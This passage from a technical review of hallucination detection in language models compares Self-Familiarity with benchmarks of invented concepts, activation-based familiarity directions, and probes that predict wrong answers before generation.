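| Alpaca-7b | 28 | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| MPT-7b | 37 | 0.794 | 0.911 |

Self-Familiarity does better on all three models, so it must also find some real concepts that the model does not know. It made 16 errors in total on MPT-7b, so even if all 16 were unknown real concepts that it accepted, it still caught the other 21. By the same reasoning, it caught at least 7 on each of the other two models. This matters because users are more likely to ask about a new drug such as Skytrofa than about one that does not exist.

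### The test on TruthfulQA

The paper also reports a test of Vicuna-13b on 200 random questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human falsehoods. This is the paper's only test with graded answers, and GPT-4 graded them against sample true and false answers. Self-Familiarity had the highest AUC of the nine methods, but that AUC was below 0.65.

This result is weak evidence about the normal version of the method, because the TruthfulQA variant scores how well the model can recover the question from its finished answer. A false answer such as "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" can easily pass this check, because it indicates a question about knuckles as clearly as a true answer would. Popular misconceptions like this one are also outside the method's scope. Still, the result does not support the paper's statement that the method "shows advanced performance in addressing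 the general setting".

No later paper appears to have rerun Self-Familiarity or used Concept-7, not even those that also estimate the risk of hallucination before the model answers, such as *HalluCana* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues, 2024) and *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026).

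## When familiarity predicts a false answer and when it does not

Self-Familiarity assumes that a model tends to answer falsely when a question contains an unfamiliar concept, and correctly when all the concepts are familiar. Luo and colleagues could not test this on Concept-7, because nobody graded the models' answers. Later studies test parts of the assumption using different measures of familiarity.

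### Answers about invented concepts

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models on more than 60,000 concepts that do not exist. A program built the concepts' names from real ones. For technical terms, it joins parts of two words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, works and places, it attaches a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer phrase such as "Wagner". Finally, it discards any name that appears in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

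Anything a model asserts about such a concept is false, so every response other than an abstention counts as a hallucination. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response was an abstention. On a sample of 120 responses, it agreed with the human annotators at least as often as they agreed with one another.

Six models answered questions about all the concepts. On average, they hallucinated on 33.4% of questions about what a concept means, but on 16.2% of questions about whether it exists. Asking what a concept means presupposes that it is real, and the models often answered as if it were. The table gives hallucination rates, in percent, for some of the models on subsets of about 1,000 concepts each. "Entities" are the invented events, works and places. For GPT-OSS, the rates cover only the responses it finished.

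| Model | Terms: existence | Terms: meaning | Entities: existence | Entities: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 51 | 8 | 24 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 48 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 2 | 41 | 4 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 29 | 29 |

An unfamiliar concept is therefore a strong warning sign for Gemma 3 12B but a weak one for Qwen 3 8B, which usually declines without any outside check. If Self-Familiarity withheld Qwen's answers to these questions, it would mostly be withholding statements that the concept does not seem to exist. Larger models are not necessarily less prone to inventing meanings, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so about twice as often as the small one. All of these models are older than the current leading ones, whose rates may differ.

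How often a model invents an answer also varies with the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports a test of four models on 15 kinds of facts about made-up subjects. For each kind, the researchers measured how well a single linear formula converts the model's internal representation of a subject into that of the answer. The better the formula fitted, the more often the models invented an answer instead of refusing, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. A familiarity score cannot reflect this difference because it is the same whatever the user asks about the concept.

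### Are invented names a fair test?

Concept-7 relies heavily on invented concepts, so it matters whether models treat them like obscure real ones. Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with rare real ones, which appear at most 15 times in the text collection, and common real ones, which appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.322 with those for common ones.

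This gives some support to using invented names as test items. Differences in caution between models would produce a correlation by themselves, but they would also raise the correlation with common concepts, which is low. However, these correlations are between overall rates, so they do not show that a detector that recognizes an invented drug name would also recognize a real drug the model has barely encountered. Two human raters also found the invented entities less specific than rare real ones, though they saw no such difference for terms.

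The models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. A developer who raises the threshold *h* faces the same trade-off. Abstaining does not guarantee that a response is accurate, either. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained false statements about related concepts.

### Asking whether the concept exists

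Given the low rates for existence questions, a system could ask the model whether the concept exists before answering, and withhold the answer if the reply is no. This check can take a few tokens instead of the 650 for Concept Guessing, and it works through an API because it needs only text. GPT-OSS describes 41% of invented terms when asked what they mean, but about 2% would pass this check.

The check would not work equally well on every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29% of invented entities when asked directly whether they exist, the same share as when asked what they mean. A model might also correctly guess from a name's form that a drug is real and still know nothing about its use. Forward-Inference, which asks whether the model is familiar with a concept, worked poorly on some of the small models Luo and colleagues tested. No published study appears to have compared either question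 with Concept Guessing on newer models.

### Reading familiarity from internal activity

A developer with access to a model's activations may be able to tell whether the model recognizes a name without asking it about the name. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in this space that indicate whether the model recognizes a name.

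They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. To find candidate directions, they used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. For each direction $j$, they calculated the share of known names on which it was active, $f_j^{\text{known}}$, and the corresponding share of unknown names:

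$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A score near 1 means the direction is active almost only on known names. The researchers reversed the subtraction to find directions for unknown names. For both known and unknown names, they chose the direction whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest. The direction for known names was active on "Yellow Submarine", and the one for unknown names was active on "Turquoise Submarine".

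The researchers then changed these signals to see whether they affect the model's answers. Adding a multiple of a direction $d$ to the activation $x$ gives

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also produced a refusal about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

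This is good evidence that familiarity with a name helps determine whether a model answers, as Self-Familiarity assumes. It also shows why asking a model whether it knows a name can fail. When the researchers asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it leaned toward "Yes", even though its activations distinguished known from unknown names.

### Predicting the error before the answer

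Other researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to predict errors directly. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported an average accuracy of 84% across 15 kinds of tasks. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* describes a newer probe that estimates how often the model would answer a question wrong over many attempts.

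To train it, Amina Miftakhova and Alexey Zaytsev had the model answer each training question ten times and recorded the share of wrong answers. A question with three wrong answers has a target of 0.3. Earlier probes learned from a single answer, which would label the same question either 0 or 1. The new probe takes a weighted average of the activations $h_j$ of the question's tokens and converts it into a risk between 0 and 1:

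$$\hat{p} = \sigma\left(w^\top \sum_j \alpha_j h_j + b\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $w$, $b$ and the rule that determines the weights $\alpha_j$ are learned in training. The weights let the probe rely more on the most informative tokens.

The table shows the lowest and highest AUCs across five models with up to nine billion parameters each. The test sets are SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which are established collections of short-answer questions.

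| Method | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | 0.52–0.57 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.50–0.60 |
| Model's stated confidence before answering | 0.51–0.58 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Simple probe with equal weights | 0.56–0.70 | 0.59–0.64 | 0.57–0.60 |
| New probe | 0.69–0.86 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.59–0.75 |
| Same kind of probe, applied after the answer | 0.79–0.88 | 0.68–0.77 | 0.68–0.75 |

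The new probe clearly beats asking the model whether it will answer correctly, which does little better than guessing. Models may be able to identify a made-up name without being able to predict whether they will answer an ordinary question correctly. The probe is weakest on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and there it usually does worse than a probe that can also read the answer.

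These AUCs are lower than Self-Familiarity's on Concept-7, but the probe has to predict wrong answers, not badly explained concepts.

Once trained, the probe is much faster. It generates no text and works well on activations from the middle layers, so the system can stop the calculation early. But a developer first needs questions with reference answers, and must grade ten responses to each and repeat the training for every model. Miftakhova and Zaytsev also trained a separate probe for each test set. Self-Familiarity needs only a list of well-known concepts to set its threshold. It can also identify the concept to look up, whereas the probe gives one risk estimate for the whole question. In practice, both require a model whose weights the developer can run.

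### Do probes learn what the model knows?

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) object that a probe may learn which questions are hard instead of what the model knows. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can do well by predicting an error for every history question. It can also learn that yes-or-no questions are easier, because a random guess is right half the time.

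Seo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict Llama-3-8B's errors from the question alone. The classifier used the output of sBERT, a text-analysis model with only 22.7 million parameters, and had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. The researchers subtracted the classifier's AUC from the AUC of a probe on Llama's own activations, and attributed the difference to information about the model.

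On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.89 and the question-only classifier had an AUC of 0.83, a difference of 0.06. When the researchers trained and tested on different subject areas, the AUCs fell to 0.70 and 0.58, a difference of 0.13. These differences are rough because AUCs are not strictly additive. Still, the probe lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing when it could no longer rely on the subject area.

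The objection applies to Miftakhova and Zaytsev's probe, since they trained and tested it on questions from the same collections. Their comparison with question length rules out length as a shortcut, but the probe could still rely on the subject area or the type of question. One of their collections, HotpotQA, is among those on which the question-only classifier did well, predicting Llama-3-8B's errors with an AUC of 0.70.

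Self-Familiarity is less exposed to this problem because it does not learn from examples of right and wrong answers, so it cannot learn that a model is weak in history and then refuse every history question. Seo and colleagues criticize an earlier dataset whose questions have fixed "unanswerable" labels, because a method can sort them without any information about the model. This criticism also applies to the invented concepts in Concept-7, Self-Familiarity's test set, because their labels are fixed too. But Self-Familiarity also detected some real concepts that particular models did not know.

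Self-Familiarity could still be measuring how obscure a concept is in general. Seo and colleagues' subtraction does not suit methods that produce a single confidence score, but exchanging scores between models would be a simple alternative test. If Vicuna-13b's familiarity scores predicted MPT-7b's knowledge gaps as well as MPT-7b's own scores did, the method would be measuring general obscurity. Even that could be useful to a developer, but a list of word frequencies might then do the same job with very little computation.

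### False answers about familiar concepts

A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact that the user wants. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) describes this problem in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The models' activations separated familiar athletes from unfamiliar ones, but the smallest model was not reliable about any of 42 familiar athletes, and the larger models were reliable about at most 19. Ferrando and colleagues found that correctness is harder to detect than familiarity. Their best direction for separating right from wrong answers in a small Gemma chat model had an AUC of 0.73.

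Models also give wrong answers when they do have the fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) studied these errors with nearly the same procedure. The two papers share several authors, so they do not independently confirm each other.

The researchers took short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and had each model answer each one six times, once by greedy search and five times by sampling. If all six answers were right, they concluded that the model knew the fact. They then put the question in a different prompt and checked whether the answer changed. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used a request in the voice of a child with a school project, and a story about two students, with deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* added ordinary requests for help and instructions to be truthful.

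In *HACK*, the models then wrongly answered 3.7% to 13.9% of the questions they had consistently answered correctly before. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after being told to be truthful and accurate. The test's format may explain a small part of the effect, because the first stage included three sample questions with answers and the second included only one.

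As a check, the researchers adjusted the models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had got wrong all six times, which suggests that the two groups of errors have different causes.

Errors on known facts seem to be a minority of all errors. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B got 66.0% of the questions right all six times and 30.6% wrong all six times. In the realistic setting, it failed on 5.2% of the known questions, or about 3.4% of all questions. Leaving aside the few questions with mixed results, if it also failed on every question it had never answered correctly, known facts account for roughly one error in ten. The same calculation gives about one in twenty on Natural Questions. But Self-Familiarity cannot catch all the remaining errors. Many may involve a familiar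 concept and an unknown fact, and neither paper reports how many do.

Detectors that look for uncertainty also miss some errors on known facts. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports that models made 10% to 40% of their errors on known facts with high certainty, and *HACK* reports 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Simhi and colleagues found that probes on internal activations caught these high-certainty errors more reliably than certainty scores or special prompts. Neither paper tests Self-Familiarity, but a model that can name Greenland's national animal presumably also recognizes Greenland, so the question would pass its check.

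It is unclear whether familiarity with a wrong answer causes errors. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that about 40% to 70% of models' wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer, such as a better-known film director, but chance alone could produce a figure in this range. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which tested models on questions about scientists, the wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those that models got wrong. The researchers instead attribute the errors to specific associations, such as a strong link between a scientist and an institution, which can outweigh a condition stated in the question.

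A model may also answer despite internal signs that it should not. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly ten models initially preferred answering to abstaining. The strength of this preference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, but the models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.
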